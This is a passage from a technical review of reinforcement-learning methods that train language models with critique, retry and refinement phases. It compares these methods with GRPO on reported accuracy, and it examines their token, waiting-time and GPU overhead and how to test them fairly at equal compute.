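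R3L also gives successes more weight. GRPO's positive and negative advantages are equal in total magnitude, and Shi and colleagues argue that this gives failures too much influence on the update. Lowering the probability of a wrong action doesn't determine which action should replace it, so the policy may become more erratic. Reinforcing a success raises the probability of actions that are known to work.

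The rule in the main text gives the best attempt in a group an advantage of 3, multiplies other positive advantages by 3, and leaves negative ones unchanged. Taken literally, this would reward every attempt in a group where all fail, because they all tie for best. The appendix has a more workable rule that gives an attempt with full reward an advantage of 1 and multiplies only other positive advantages by 3.

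With 0/1 rewards, the appendix's rule would lower the advantage of a lone success among eight attempts from GRPO's 2.65 to 1, although it would raise the advantage of a success where successes are common. The rule also never uses the factor of 3 with these rewards, so changing the factor should not affect results on mathematics. Yet across five values of the factor, the smallest model's accuracy ranged from 67.1% to 73.2% on GSM8K and from 37.2% to 42.4% on MATH-500. If the appendix describes the code that produced these scores, R3L's results can vary by five or six points by chance alone.

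### R3L on agent tasks and mathematics

The agent tests were ALFWorld; WebShop, a simulated online shop; and ScienceWorld, where agents carry out experiments described in text. The scores are average rewards times 100.

| Model | Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 72.0 | 61.4 | 36.6 |
| | Critique-GRPO | 91.4 | 61.3 | 31.4 |
| | R3L | 92.8 | 66.3 | 38.5 |
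| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 93.3 | 70.9 | 37.8 |
| | Critique-GRPO | 92.1 | 71.4 | 38.8 |
| | R3L | 94.8 | 75.7 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 91.2 | 69.5 | 36.8 |
| | Critique-GRPO | 94.2 | 72.5 | 37.4 |
| | R3L | 96.2 | 74.6 | 39.8 |

For mathematics, the models trained on a large problem collection and took six tests. These are the unweighted averages:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Critique-GRPO | R3L |
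|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.0 | 23.8 | 30.7 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.6 | 50.0 | 36.9 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 67.3 |

R3L beats GRPO in all 27 comparisons across three models and nine tests, so it is believable that R3L has an advantage, though the size of that advantage is uncertain. On the 7B model, R3L's lead in ALFWorld is two of the 140 tasks. The paper also gives conflicting scores for what appears to be the same setting. The smallest R3L model scores 38.5 on ScienceWorld in the main results and 48.2 in an experiment on group size.

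The largest relative improvement, 52%, comes from GSM8K, where the smallest model scored 47.4% with GRPO and 72.1% with R3L. But the untrained model scored 66.5%, so most of that gap comes from GRPO making the model worse. When the models trained on GSM8K's own problems, GRPO reached 81.4% and R3L 86.7%.

Critique-GRPO's result on the 7B model is also odd. Zhang and colleagues reported a clear gain over GRPO on a model of the same family and size, but here the method left the model almost ten points worse than before training. In the CriticOPD experiments, Critique-GRPO also left its models below their starting scores. The method may be sensitive to implementation details, so a win over one version of it is weak evidence for R3L.

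Removing the retries from the smallest model lowered its score from 92.8 to 89.4 on ALFWorld and from 72.1 to 56.2 on GSM8K. Removing the restriction on credit lowered them by only 1.4 and 1.5 points. Those drops are smaller than the apparent run-to-run variation, although the restriction helped on eight of the nine tests and made no difference on the ninth.

R3L depends on retries that succeed. In ALFWorld, 74% of the 7B model's retries scored higher than the original attempt, though some fresh attempts would have too. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rate was only 13%, and R3L finished below GRPO, at 49.5 against 52.1.

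## Extra tokens and extra waiting in a two-phase step

A failed retry takes about as much computation as a successful one, so the gains from successful retries have to justify the computation spent on all of them. A second phase adds both tokens and waiting, but not always in proportion. A method may generate only slightly more text than GRPO and still take twice as long.

### The tokens generated for one question

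Suppose the policy writes $n$ direct responses averaging $L$ tokens, and a share $f$ of groups then goes through the second phase. In those groups, each response gets a critique of $K$ tokens and a refinement of $L$ tokens. The average number of tokens generated per question is

$$T = nL + f\,n\,(K+L).$$

Ordinary GRPO with eight answers generates $8L$ tokens. The table below is an illustration based on Critique-GRPO, with seven direct responses and critiques of 683 tokens each. The assumptions are that every answer has 4,000 tokens and that 29% of groups fail completely. The 29% is the share of training questions that Qwen2.5-7B still failed four times in a row after GRPO.

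| Text generated | Tokens per question | Relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO: 8 answers | 32,000 | 1.00 |
| 7 answers, 7 critiques and 7 refinements | 60,781 | 1.90 |
| 7 answers and 7 critiques, with refinements only for all-failed groups | 40,901 | 1.28 |
| 7 answers, with critiques and refinements only for all-failed groups | about 37,500 | 1.17 |

The main text of Critique-GRPO describes the 1.28 version, in which the critic comments on every answer but the policy refines only groups where every answer failed. If a program checks the answers, the critiques of the other groups are unnecessary, and skipping them lowers the figure to 1.17.

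The number of tokens generated depends heavily on how often all the direct responses in a group fail. If the policy solves a question 10% of the time, all seven direct responses fail 48% of the time, and even the two-phase version that uses the fewest tokens generates 1.36 times as much text as GRPO. At Qwen3-8B's group failure rate of 3.75%, the total is about 29,200 tokens, compared with GRPO's 32,000. The two methods generate the same amount of text when about 12% of groups fail. Below that rate, the two-phase step generates less because most questions contribute only seven answers to the update, instead of GRPO's eight.

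Equal answer lengths are a simplifying assumption. Questions the policy gets wrong seven times probably get longer answers, so 29% of the groups could account for much more than 29% of the text. Refinements may be shorter than first answers, as they were late in ThinkTwice's training, and that would offset some of the extra length.

### Equal updates and equal budgets

Zhang and colleagues compare updates of equal size, which in the example means eight answers, or 32,000 tokens. But if every group goes through the second phase, Critique-GRPO generates 60,781 tokens and discards almost half of them.

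Discarding text before the update reduces the computation in the update, but not the time spent generating the text. *Learn from the Gap* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the answers generated separately from those used in the update. Its method, FastRL, drops near-duplicate answers to save work in the update, and needs a second mechanism to reduce the number of answers it generates.

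A fairer comparison fixes the number of answers generated. For $N$ drafts and $G$ refinements, Hatamizadeh and colleagues give the cost of iGRPO relative to GRPO as

$$\frac{C_{\text{iGRPO}}}{C_{\text{GRPO}}} = \frac{N+G}{G_{\text{GRPO}}}$$

and set $N + G$ equal to GRPO's usual group size. Eight drafts and eight refinements replace a group of sixteen, and four of each replace a group of eight. In the example, four drafts and four refinements come to 32,000 tokens, the same as GRPO.

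With the equal budget, the update covers only the four refinements but still processes as many tokens as GRPO's update on eight answers. Each refinement has a 4,000-token draft in its prompt, which the trainer has to process to compute the refinement's probabilities, so the four refinements involve 4 × 8,000 = 32,000 tokens. Critique-GRPO avoids this by removing the earlier answer and the critique from the training prompt.

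With the same budget of 32,000 tokens, Critique-GRPO would have a very small group. One answer, its critique and its refinement total 8,683 tokens, so the budget covers only three such sets.

### Longer critiques and longer prompts

GPT-4o wrote the 683-token critiques directly. A reasoning model used as the critic would first work through the problem, so its critique could be as long as an answer. The next table varies only critique length.

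| Critique | Second phase for every group | Second phase for 29% of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict filled in by a program | 1.75 | 1.13 |
| 683 tokens | 1.90 | 1.17 |
| 2,079 tokens | 2.20 | 1.26 |
| 4,000 tokens | 2.63 | 1.38 |

Refinements make up most of the extra text unless the critiques are very long. A critique that gives only a verdict adds the fewest tokens, and it still accounted for more than half of Critique-GRPO's gain on Qwen2.5-7B. If an outside service writes the critiques, it charges for those tokens and they don't use the trainer's GPU time, but the policy still has to wait for them.

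The second phase also adds 60,781 input tokens, as many as the whole step generates. The critic reads 28,000 tokens to criticise seven answers. To refine them, the policy reads the answers again with their critiques, which adds another 32,781 tokens.

A model reads much faster than it writes, because it can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to generate an answer one token at a time. In *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026), writing tokens took over 90% of generation time. That was in single-phase training, so reading should take a larger share when every refinement prompt contains an earlier answer.

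Prefix caching can avoid some of the prompt processing. The generation software stores its intermediate results for text it has processed and reuses them when another prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. In iGRPO, all the refinements of a question have the same draft in their prompts, so the software needs to process that draft only once. In Critique-GRPO, each refinement starts from a different answer, so the prompts share little beyond the instructions and the question.

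Cached results are valid only for the weights that produced them. ThinkTwice updates the policy between the direct responses and the refinements, so the updated policy has to process the chosen solution again. Its eight refinements can then share the result.

In *ROSE* (2026), prefix caching made generation up to 3.4 times faster during agent training on eight GPUs. An agent rereads its growing history at every turn, so a method with a single round of refinement would probably gain much less from caching.

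### Waiting for the slowest answer

In synchronous training, the update waits until all the text for the step is ready. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, divide the step time into generation, scoring, the update, and sending the new weights to the generation software:

$$T_{\text{step}} = T_{\text{generation}} + T_{\text{scoring}} + T_{\text{update}} + T_{\text{sync}}.$$

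If the whole batch moves through a two-phase step together, the generation time is the sum of the times taken by the slowest direct response, the slowest critique and the slowest refinement.

The slowest answer can take far longer than the rest. In one training step described in *EfficientRollout* (2026), half the answers finished within 10 seconds, 90% within 16 seconds and 99% within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123 seconds. *BatchGen* (2026) reports that eight or fewer of 256 answers were still unfinished for 30–80% of generation time on 16 GPUs, leaving at least half of the GPUs idle during that time.

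Suppose a synchronous two-phase step follows the timings in *EfficientRollout*, and the critiques take 10 seconds. All the GPUs start on direct responses at time zero. Almost all the answers are ready by 30 seconds, but the last one arrives at 123 seconds. The critic finishes at 133 seconds, and the policy starts the refinements. Almost all of those are ready by 163 seconds, but the last one arrives at 256 seconds. Only then can the trainer score the last refinement and update the policy. Generation has taken 2.1 times as long as in a single-phase step.

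Refining only the all-failed groups saves many tokens but may hardly shorten the wait. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation* found an average of 2.8 extremely long answers in a batch of 128, or about 2.2%. If 37 of 128 questions go through the second phase with seven refinements each, the policy generates 259 refinements. At the same rate, about six of them would be extremely long, and the chance of none is 0.3%. A fixed budget doesn't remove this wait either, since four drafts followed by four refinements contain as many tokens as eight direct responses but require waiting for the slowest answer twice.

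Sharing the work more evenly among GPUs does little to shorten generation. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) calculates the shortest possible generation time from two limits, the average work per GPU group and the duration of the longest answer. The longest answer determined this minimum in every workload, and actual times were within 5% of it. Even a scheduler that knew every answer's length in advance finished within 0.2% of the ordinary scheduler's time.

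A limit on answer length caps the wait. On a set of competition problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the median answer in *TAILROLL* had 5,434 tokens, so the longest answer was only about 1.5 times the median. A tight limit also cuts off more answers before they finish, which leaves more failures to repair in the second phase.

### Starting refinements early

The second phase of a question depends on its own direct responses, not those of other questions, so the software can start refining it as soon as they are ready. In the example, a question whose direct responses take 16 seconds could have its critiques by 26 seconds. Even if one of its refinements took 123 seconds, that refinement would be ready after 149 seconds instead of 256.

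These early refinements can use GPUs that would otherwise be mostly unused. A GPU has to load all the model's weights to produce one token, but the same load can produce a token for each of many answers. In *TAILROLL*, each answer progressed half as fast when a GPU group was writing 256 answers instead of one, so total output was 128 times as high. Adding refinements to a group with only a few unfinished answers therefore takes little extra time, although it slows those answers somewhat.

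Slow questions limit the gain. Under Critique-GRPO's restricted rule, one correct answer is enough to rule out a second phase for a question, but the software can't classify a group as all-failed until its last answer is ready. An answer that reaches the length limit without a conclusion counts as wrong, so the slowest questions are probably among those that most need refinement. If the 123-second answer belongs to an all-failed group, its refinement can't start any earlier than in the synchronous timeline.

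The trainer can also start computing on finished groups before all the text is ready. Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, point out that all the text still comes from the same policy if the trainer waits until the end to update the weights. In their tests, GPUs sat idle for 13–30% of all GPU-hours (the number of GPUs times the hours they are in use or reserved). Letting the idle GPUs start on finished groups, and gathering the remaining answers on fewer GPUs, made training up to 1.36 times as fast.

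Their tests had no critique phase, but the idea suits Critique-GRPO's restricted rule, under which a group with at least one correct direct response is complete after the first phase. The trainer could process those groups while the policy refines the all-failed ones, so part of the second phase would overlap with work the step needs anyway.

When the current policy criticises its own answers, its weights are already in memory. A separate, frozen critic with eight billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes more for its weights, at two bytes per parameter. The critic can run on its own GPUs, which may stand idle between critiques, or share the policy's GPUs, which leaves less memory for generating many answers at once.

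The software can also swap the critic in and the policy out, then reverse the swap before refinement. Jacob and colleagues measured ordinary switches between generation and training at 0.2–3.6% of GPU-hours. Swapping a critic adds two more switches per step, though each should take less time because a frozen critic has no training state to move. The larger problem is that a single swap for the whole batch brings back the wait for the slowest direct response.

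### Asynchronous generation

Asynchronous training usually runs generation and updates at the same time on separate GPUs. A GPU that has finished its answers can start on new questions or refine finished answers while a slow answer continues on another GPU. A question that goes through two phases still takes longer from start to finish, but the GPUs can do other work instead of sitting idle.

"Asynchronous rollout" can also have a milder meaning. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for checking some attempts while others are still being written. Zhang and colleagues used asynchronous rollouts to limit the overhead of Critique-GRPO.

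When generation overlaps with updates, the trainer learns from text written by an older policy. The survey by Gholipour and colleagues measures this as policy lag, the number of updates between the policy that wrote the text and the policy being trained. If each phase takes as long as one update, a direct response is one update old when it reaches the trainer in a single-phase system, but two updates old in a two-phase group, because it has to wait for the refinement. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) calls this ageing after completion "waiting staleness".

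Training on text generated by older weights can be unstable. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama models and varied how many updates passed before the generation software received new weights. The largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to this interval, so doubling the interval roughly halved the rate. If a second phase required twice the interval, the slower learning could cancel much of the time saved. A lower learning rate sometimes only postponed the collapse, so a short test run could miss the problem. Their version of GRPO had no added correction for old text, and such a correction might allow a higher rate.

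A trainer can reject text generated by a policy that is too many versions old. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, allowed a lag of at most four policy versions when training agents to work in a computer terminal. But *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns that filtering by completion time can favour short answers. In a two-phase method, the groups that need refinement are among the slowest, so a strict age limit could remove many of the difficult questions that the second phase was meant to help with.

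Asynchronous training can also leave GPUs idle. On one workload in *TAILROLL*, the share of idle time during generation was 17% with synchronous training, 22% when the trainer accepted text one update old, and 26.5% at two updates. The trainer no longer had to wait, but the system assigned answers to GPU groups in turn and never moved them, so queues built up for some groups while others ran out of work.

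### Refining answers from an earlier step

Another way to remove the wait between phases is to use stored answers. In GC-RL, the policy critiques answers from earlier steps, so it can write critiques and new answers at the same time. In Critique-GRPO, the policy could similarly write direct responses to new questions alongside refinements for the previous step's all-failed groups, and it could start both at once if the critiques were ready.

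The failed answers would then be one update old. After a single small update, the policy probably still makes most of the same mistakes. If answers were stored for many steps, more of the critiques would address mistakes the policy no longer makes.

How an old draft affects the update depends on which responses the method trains on. iGRPO trains only on refinements and keeps the draft in the prompt, so an old draft doesn't make the refinements off-policy. Critique-GRPO also trains on the direct responses, which would come from the older policy. Its advantages would then be based on comparing failed responses from that policy with a refinement from the next one.

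### From generation time to step time

The same second phase can look cheap on one system and expensive on another, because generation takes up a different share of the step. If generation accounts for a share $g$ of the original cost and the second phase multiplies it by $m$, the total rises by

$$g\,(m-1),$$

provided that nothing overlaps and the other parts of the step cost the same as before.

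Two 2026 reports show how much $g$ can vary. Ma and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write programs with machine-checked proofs. A step took about an hour on 32 GPUs, with about a third of that time spent on generation and just over half on the update. In Wei and colleagues' terminal-agent runs with a four-billion-parameter model, generation accounted for about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU-hours.

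| Cost of generation relative to GRPO | Total increase if generation is a third | Total increase if generation is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.17 times | 6% | 14% |
| 1.28 times | 9% | 22% |
| 1.90 times | 30% | 72% |
| 2.08 times, as in the synchronous timeline | 36% | 86% |

The first three rows assume the cost of generation rises in proportion to the number of tokens. The last row uses the waiting time from the example, which could apply even to a method that generates only 1.17 times as many tokens. So whether a method adds 14% or 86% to the cost of the same training run could depend mostly on how well the software fills the waiting time.

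The two shares also measure different things. Ma and colleagues divide up a step's wall-clock time, while Wei and colleagues count only the GPU time that each part of the system needs, so they leave out some of the waiting.

The update took an unusually large share of each step's time in the code-proof run. The system kept the model's parameters and the optimizer's data in the host computers' memory and moved them to the GPUs as needed, which probably slowed the update. On such a system, even a wasteful second phase adds a fairly small percentage to the step's time. A faster update would raise that percentage without changing how long the second phase takes.

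## What the published overhead figures measure

Published measurements of generation time with a second phase range from a third less than GRPO's to twice GRPO's. Some of the widest disagreement is over Critique-GRPO. Zhang and colleagues report that it adds 2% to 6% to the GPU-hours of training, while Shi and colleagues, who ran it as a baseline for R3L, found that it roughly doubled generation time.

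The table below also includes self-rewriting, from Yao, Huang and colleagues' *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement*. In the second phase, the model rewrites its own correct reasoning, and it then trains on the result.

| Method | What was counted | Hardware named with the figure | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B | GPU-hours over 300 steps | A800 | GRPO | 245 against 240 (+2%) |
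| Critique-GRPO, Qwen3-8B | GPU-hours over 300 steps | A800 | GRPO | 315 against 296 (+6%) |
| Critique-GRPO, rerun for R3L | Generation time per step | 16 H20s | GRPO | +86% to +102% |
| R3L | Generation time per step | 16 H20s | GRPO | −6% to −33% |
| ThinkTwice, Qwen3-4B | Clock time over 300 steps | 2 H100s | GRPO | 9.42 against 9.15 hours (+3%) |
| Self-distillation with self-critiques | Share of step time | none | its own step | 6% |
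| Self-distillation with GPT-5-mini's critiques | Share of step time | none | its own step | about 20% |
| Self-rewriting | Training time | none | GRPO | about +10% |

### Two prices for Critique-GRPO

In the runs that produced the 2% and 6% overhead figures, GPT-4o wrote the critiques on OpenAI's machines. The GPU-hours can include time spent waiting for those critiques, but not the computation used to generate them. If the critic comments on all seven answers to each of the 4,000 training questions, one pass through the data takes 28,000 critiques, or about 19 million tokens at 683 tokens each, not counting critiques that the software rejects and requests again. The cost table omits the self-critique runs, in which Qwen3-8B wrote the critiques itself.

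Qwen3-8B has the larger overhead, although it left far fewer questions unsolved after GRPO training than Qwen2.5-7B. A method that refines only all-failed groups would be expected to add more overhead for the model that fails more often. Longer answers may partly explain Qwen3-8B's larger overhead, because they make generation a larger share of each step. The failure rates also come from the end of GRPO training, and the two models' rates may have been closer earlier.

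Still, the low figures suggest that the second phase ran for only some of the groups. If it refined every answer, the policy would generate fourteen answers per question instead of eight, or 75% more text. For that to add only 2% or 6% to the total, either generation would have to account for about 3% or 9% of the GPU-hours, or most of the refinements would have to run on GPUs that were otherwise idle, and neither is likely for a reasoning model.

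It is unclear how many GPUs the runs used. Zhang and colleagues give the training time for "a single NVIDIA A800 GPU" but elsewhere mention 40. The 240 hours would be ten days on one GPU, or 48 minutes per step, but only six hours if divided among 40, or 72 seconds per step. Forty seems more likely, since the usual training state for seven billion parameters takes about 112 gigabytes and an A800 has at most 80. The number matters because one slow answer can leave the other 39 GPUs idle, while a single GPU would stay busy generating it.

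Shi and colleagues describe a version of the method that uses more compute, generating eight direct responses, eight critiques and eight refinements for every question. It also keeps the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which the original method drops. Its generation time is therefore a reasonable guide to how much time a second phase adds when it always runs. The original 2% and 6% figures probably apply to a second phase that runs occasionally and uses an outside critic.

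### Short critiques that take longer than their length suggests

The second phase of critique-conditioned self-distillation consists of critiques and the teacher's scoring, with no refinements. In the puzzle runs by Maniparambil and colleagues, each step had only 16 to 18 critiques. When a frozen copy of the starting model wrote them, the critiques averaged 175 tokens and made up 0.4% of the generated text, but generating them took about 13 of the step's 219 seconds, or 6%.

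Swapping the model's weights in and out accounts for one of those six percentage points. Reading the prompts probably accounts for some of the rest. Each critique prompt had about 6,770 tokens, so the model read about 122,000 tokens to write 18 critiques totaling about 3,000. Generating only 18 short critiques also uses a small part of the GPUs' capacity, and the step can't finish until the last one is done.

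GPT-5-mini returned about 3,000 tokens per critique, including its reasoning, and waiting for the critiques took around a fifth of the step time. GPT-5-mini did not run on the training GPUs, and Maniparambil and colleagues note that other answers could be generated during the wait.

Both percentages are shares of a step that already includes the critiques, so they understate the increase over a step without them. A fifth of 255 seconds is 51 seconds, which leaves 204 seconds for everything else and makes the increase 25%. The same subtraction for the self-critique run leaves 206 seconds, so the two measurements agree well. The 6% seems to cover only writing the critiques and swapping the weights, so the time the teacher takes to score the criticised answers would be extra.

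### How a method with retries can be faster

R3L had a shorter generation time than GRPO, Critique-GRPO and Reflect-GRPO in all four settings that Shi and colleagues measured. Reflect-GRPO rewards the text of a reflection when the retry that follows succeeds. The table gives seconds per step, first for generation and then for the update.

| Setting | GRPO | Reflect-GRPO | Critique-GRPO | R3L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
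| Qwen2.5-1.5B, household tasks | 406 + 88 | 493 + 109 | 756 + 94 | 372 + 104 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 343 + 55 | 418 + 74 | 647 + 59 | 292 + 87 |
| Qwen3-4B, household tasks | 714 + 189 | 836 + 219 | 1,357 + 197 | 670 + 209 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 1,148 + 121 | 1,393 + 147 | 2,318 + 130 | 774 + 226 |

R3L starts with four attempts, compared with GRPO's eight, and adds four reports of about 500 tokens each. It saves tokens by retrying only some of the attempts and restarting those partway through, so a long household task that goes wrong near the end needs only a short retry.

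On the household tasks, this reduced the number of turns by 34% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one, but generation time fell by only 8% and 6%. Waiting for the attempts and reports probably used up most of the saving. R3L's updates also take longer because they include supervised training on the reports and retries. If generation and the update don't overlap, the whole step is 3–4% shorter than GRPO's in three settings and 21% shorter in the fourth.

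The fourth setting, Qwen3-4B on mathematics, is the hardest to explain. R3L took more turns than GRPO but generated its text 375 seconds faster. Shi and colleagues attribute this to dropping the drift penalty, which requires running the starting model on every answer. But GRPO's entire update took 121 seconds, and an update normally involves more computation than one pass over the same text, so most of the 375 seconds must have another cause. Dropping the penalty is also independent of retrying, so GRPO without the penalty would be the fairer baseline.

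### Second phases that replace ordinary answers

Jiao and colleagues report that 300 steps of ThinkTwice took 3% longer than 300 steps of GRPO. Half of the ThinkTwice steps appear to be refinement steps that replaced GRPO steps, so the 3% doesn't measure how much time refinement adds to ordinary training. If the other half took as long as GRPO steps, each refinement step would have taken about 6% longer than the GRPO step it replaced. ThinkTwice would have taken about twice as long as 150 steps of GRPO on the same number of problems.

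The overhead also shrank during the run as the refinements became shorter. ThinkTwice reached its best checkpoint at step 220, after 7.2 hours. At GRPO's average pace, 220 steps would have taken about 6.7 hours, so the overhead at that point was around 7%. By step 300 it had fallen to 3%.

GRPO's best checkpoint came at step 280, after 8.6 hours. If the published scores come from each method's best checkpoint, ThinkTwice got better first answers than GRPO in 16% less time. This comparison is useful, but the time to reach a best checkpoint depends partly on chance fluctuations in the scores.

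Self-rewriting also keeps the total number of answers the same. With groups of eight, the model first writes four answers to a question. If any of them is wrong, it writes four more in the usual way. If all four are right, it receives its own reasoning with an instruction to make it more organised, coherent and accurate, then writes a final answer from each rewrite. Correct rewrites get a reward of 1 and the originals get 0, so a group of correct answers can still provide a training signal.

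Yao and colleagues limit the extra time to about 10% by generating the rewrites in the same batch as the second set of four answers to other questions. Only the short final answers that follow the rewritten reasoning need another batch. The main delay probably comes from waiting, since work on a question can't continue until its first four answers are ready.

The benefit of self-rewriting is mostly shorter reasoning. After self-rewriting, Qwen3-8B averaged 2,293 tokens per answer with 78.8% accuracy, compared with 3,887 tokens and 78.2% after GRPO. The smallest model was slightly less accurate after self-rewriting than after GRPO, at 66.2% against 66.9%. Training-time figures don't include the tokens a user saves on every later question.

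The rule selects questions the model answered correctly four times, which can include questions it sometimes gets wrong. A question the model answers correctly 80% of the time passes this test 41% of the time. In 24% of cases, the question passes but the model would have made at least one mistake in its next four answers. GRPO would have learned from that mistake, so self-rewriting loses some of GRPO's signal, contrary to what Yao and colleagues say.

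### Why the percentages don't form a ranking

The overhead percentages for Critique-GRPO, ThinkTwice and self-rewriting measure different things, so they don't show which method adds the least computation. Critique-GRPO's figure on Qwen2.5-7B is the lowest, but it leaves out the critic's computation. ThinkTwice's is the next lowest and compares refinement steps with the ordinary steps they replaced. Self-rewriting's is the highest and includes both the rewriting and any time saved as answers get shorter.

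The overhead percentage also depends on how long the baseline step takes. The self-critiques in Maniparambil and colleagues' runs took 13 seconds, which is 6% of their step. The same 13 seconds would add 1% to the 1,269-second GRPO step that Shi and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B on mathematics. When a method uses additional GPUs for a critic, GPU-hours rise but clock time may stay the same.

### What each comparison keeps equal

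These differences would matter less if the accuracy comparisons all used the same amount of computation. Most hold something else constant.

| Method | Held equal with ordinary training | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Critique-GRPO | Questions and answers per update | Generated answers and critiques |
| GC-RL | Questions and answers to them | Critiques are extra |
| Critique-Coder | Training items and responses per item | Length of the responses |
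| iGRPO | Generated answers per question | Answers per update and waiting time |
| CIPO, against its larger GRPO runs | Total generated answers | Prompt length and waiting time |
| ThinkTwice | Steps, answers per step and, nearly, clock time | Number of different problems |
| Critique-conditioned self-distillation | Questions, answers and steps | The critic's and teacher's work |
| R3L | Nominal group size | Reports, partial retries and extra supervised training |
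| Self-rewriting | Group size and passes through the data | Waiting time and answer length |

None of these comparisons holds the number of generated tokens equal. Mirzaei did so for answering questions with refinement, but not for training. The ThinkTwice comparison comes closest to equal wall-clock time. iGRPO still outperformed GRPO when both generated the same number of answers, but iGRPO had to finish its drafts before it could generate its refined answers.

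### Giving GRPO the extra computation

Zhang and colleagues argue that running GRPO for more steps doesn't help, because extending training to 420 steps barely raised its best validation score. If their overhead figures are right, matching Critique-GRPO's budget would give GRPO only 6 more steps on Qwen2.5-7B and 19 more on Qwen3-8B. Based on the step times in the R3L paper, however, 300 steps of Critique-GRPO would take as long as about 520 to 580 steps of GRPO. That is well beyond the 420 steps they tested, though a model that has stopped improving may not benefit from the additional steps either.

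More answers per question are a stronger use of the budget, since they can turn an all-failed group into one with a success. In the CIPO comparison, practice at correction still beat additional direct responses. Shi and colleagues varied the group size on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They don't compare the methods at equal numbers of answers, but their scores allow a rough test. Critique-GRPO with a group size of eight generates eight direct responses and eight refinements, so it can be compared with GRPO with sixteen direct responses.

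| Test | GRPO, 8 answers | GRPO, 16 answers | Critique-GRPO, 8 answers and 8 refinements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 78.0 | 78.8 | 85.4 |
| ScienceWorld | 36.6 | 37.2 | 40.6 |
| WebShop | 62.0 | 62.8 | 64.8 |
| MATH-500 | 36.7 | 37.4 | 39.8 |
| DAPO's mathematics test | 12.3 | 12.8 | 13.3 |

Critique-GRPO scores 0.5 to 6.6 points higher than GRPO on all five tests, even though GRPO trains on almost twice as many answers. If the numbers are reliable, the gain doesn't come only from generating more attempts. But the critiques still add text, and the refinements can't begin until the critiques are ready.

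There are two reasons to doubt the numbers. In the same paper's main results, Critique-GRPO scores 31.4 on ScienceWorld and 61.3 on WebShop in what appears to be the same setting, and both scores are below those of GRPO with sixteen answers. The group-size results are also more regular than separate training runs would normally produce. Doubling the group from eight to sixteen raised the score by 0.4 to 0.8 points for all four methods on all five tests.

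Another of the paper's experiments fixes the total at eight attempts and gives successes extra weight throughout. The model scored 80.7 on ALFWorld with eight fresh attempts and 92.8 with four attempts and one retry of each. Using the four retries on fewer attempts took more rounds, which lengthened the wait and lowered the score to 91.3 when two attempts were retried and 89.6 when only one was.

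The size of the benefit from the first round is uncertain. R3L without retries scored 89.4 in the component tests, but what seems to be the same method scored 80.7 here. Retries add about 3 points or about 12, depending on which score is right.

### A fair test

A fair test would first measure all the compute the second-phase method requires, including idle GPUs and the critic. GRPO would then get the same amount of compute and could use it for more answers per question, more questions or more steps, whichever works best on a separate validation set. Both methods should use the same update rule wherever possible, so that gains from dropping the drift penalty or reweighting unlikely tokens aren't credited to self-critique.

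The test should compare the methods once with equal tokens and once with equal GPU-hours. The first comparison would show whether a refinement teaches the model more than another direct response of the same length. The second would show which method to use on a given system.

It is harder for a two-phase method to outperform GRPO when both get the same time per step. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, a Critique-GRPO step took 1.93 times as long as a GRPO step. If time grew in proportion to the number of answers, GRPO could generate about fifteen answers per question in that time instead of eight. It could probably generate more, because it would wait for the slowest answer only once per step.

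Each method also needs several training runs. If repeated runs of each method have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and a two-point lead could easily be luck. With four runs of each method, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.7.

The results should show accuracy at several compute budgets, since a second phase may help early and then stop being worth the extra compute. Reporting the share of all-failed groups throughout training would also help. For methods that refine only those groups, this share determines how much compute the second phase uses and how many questions it can help with.
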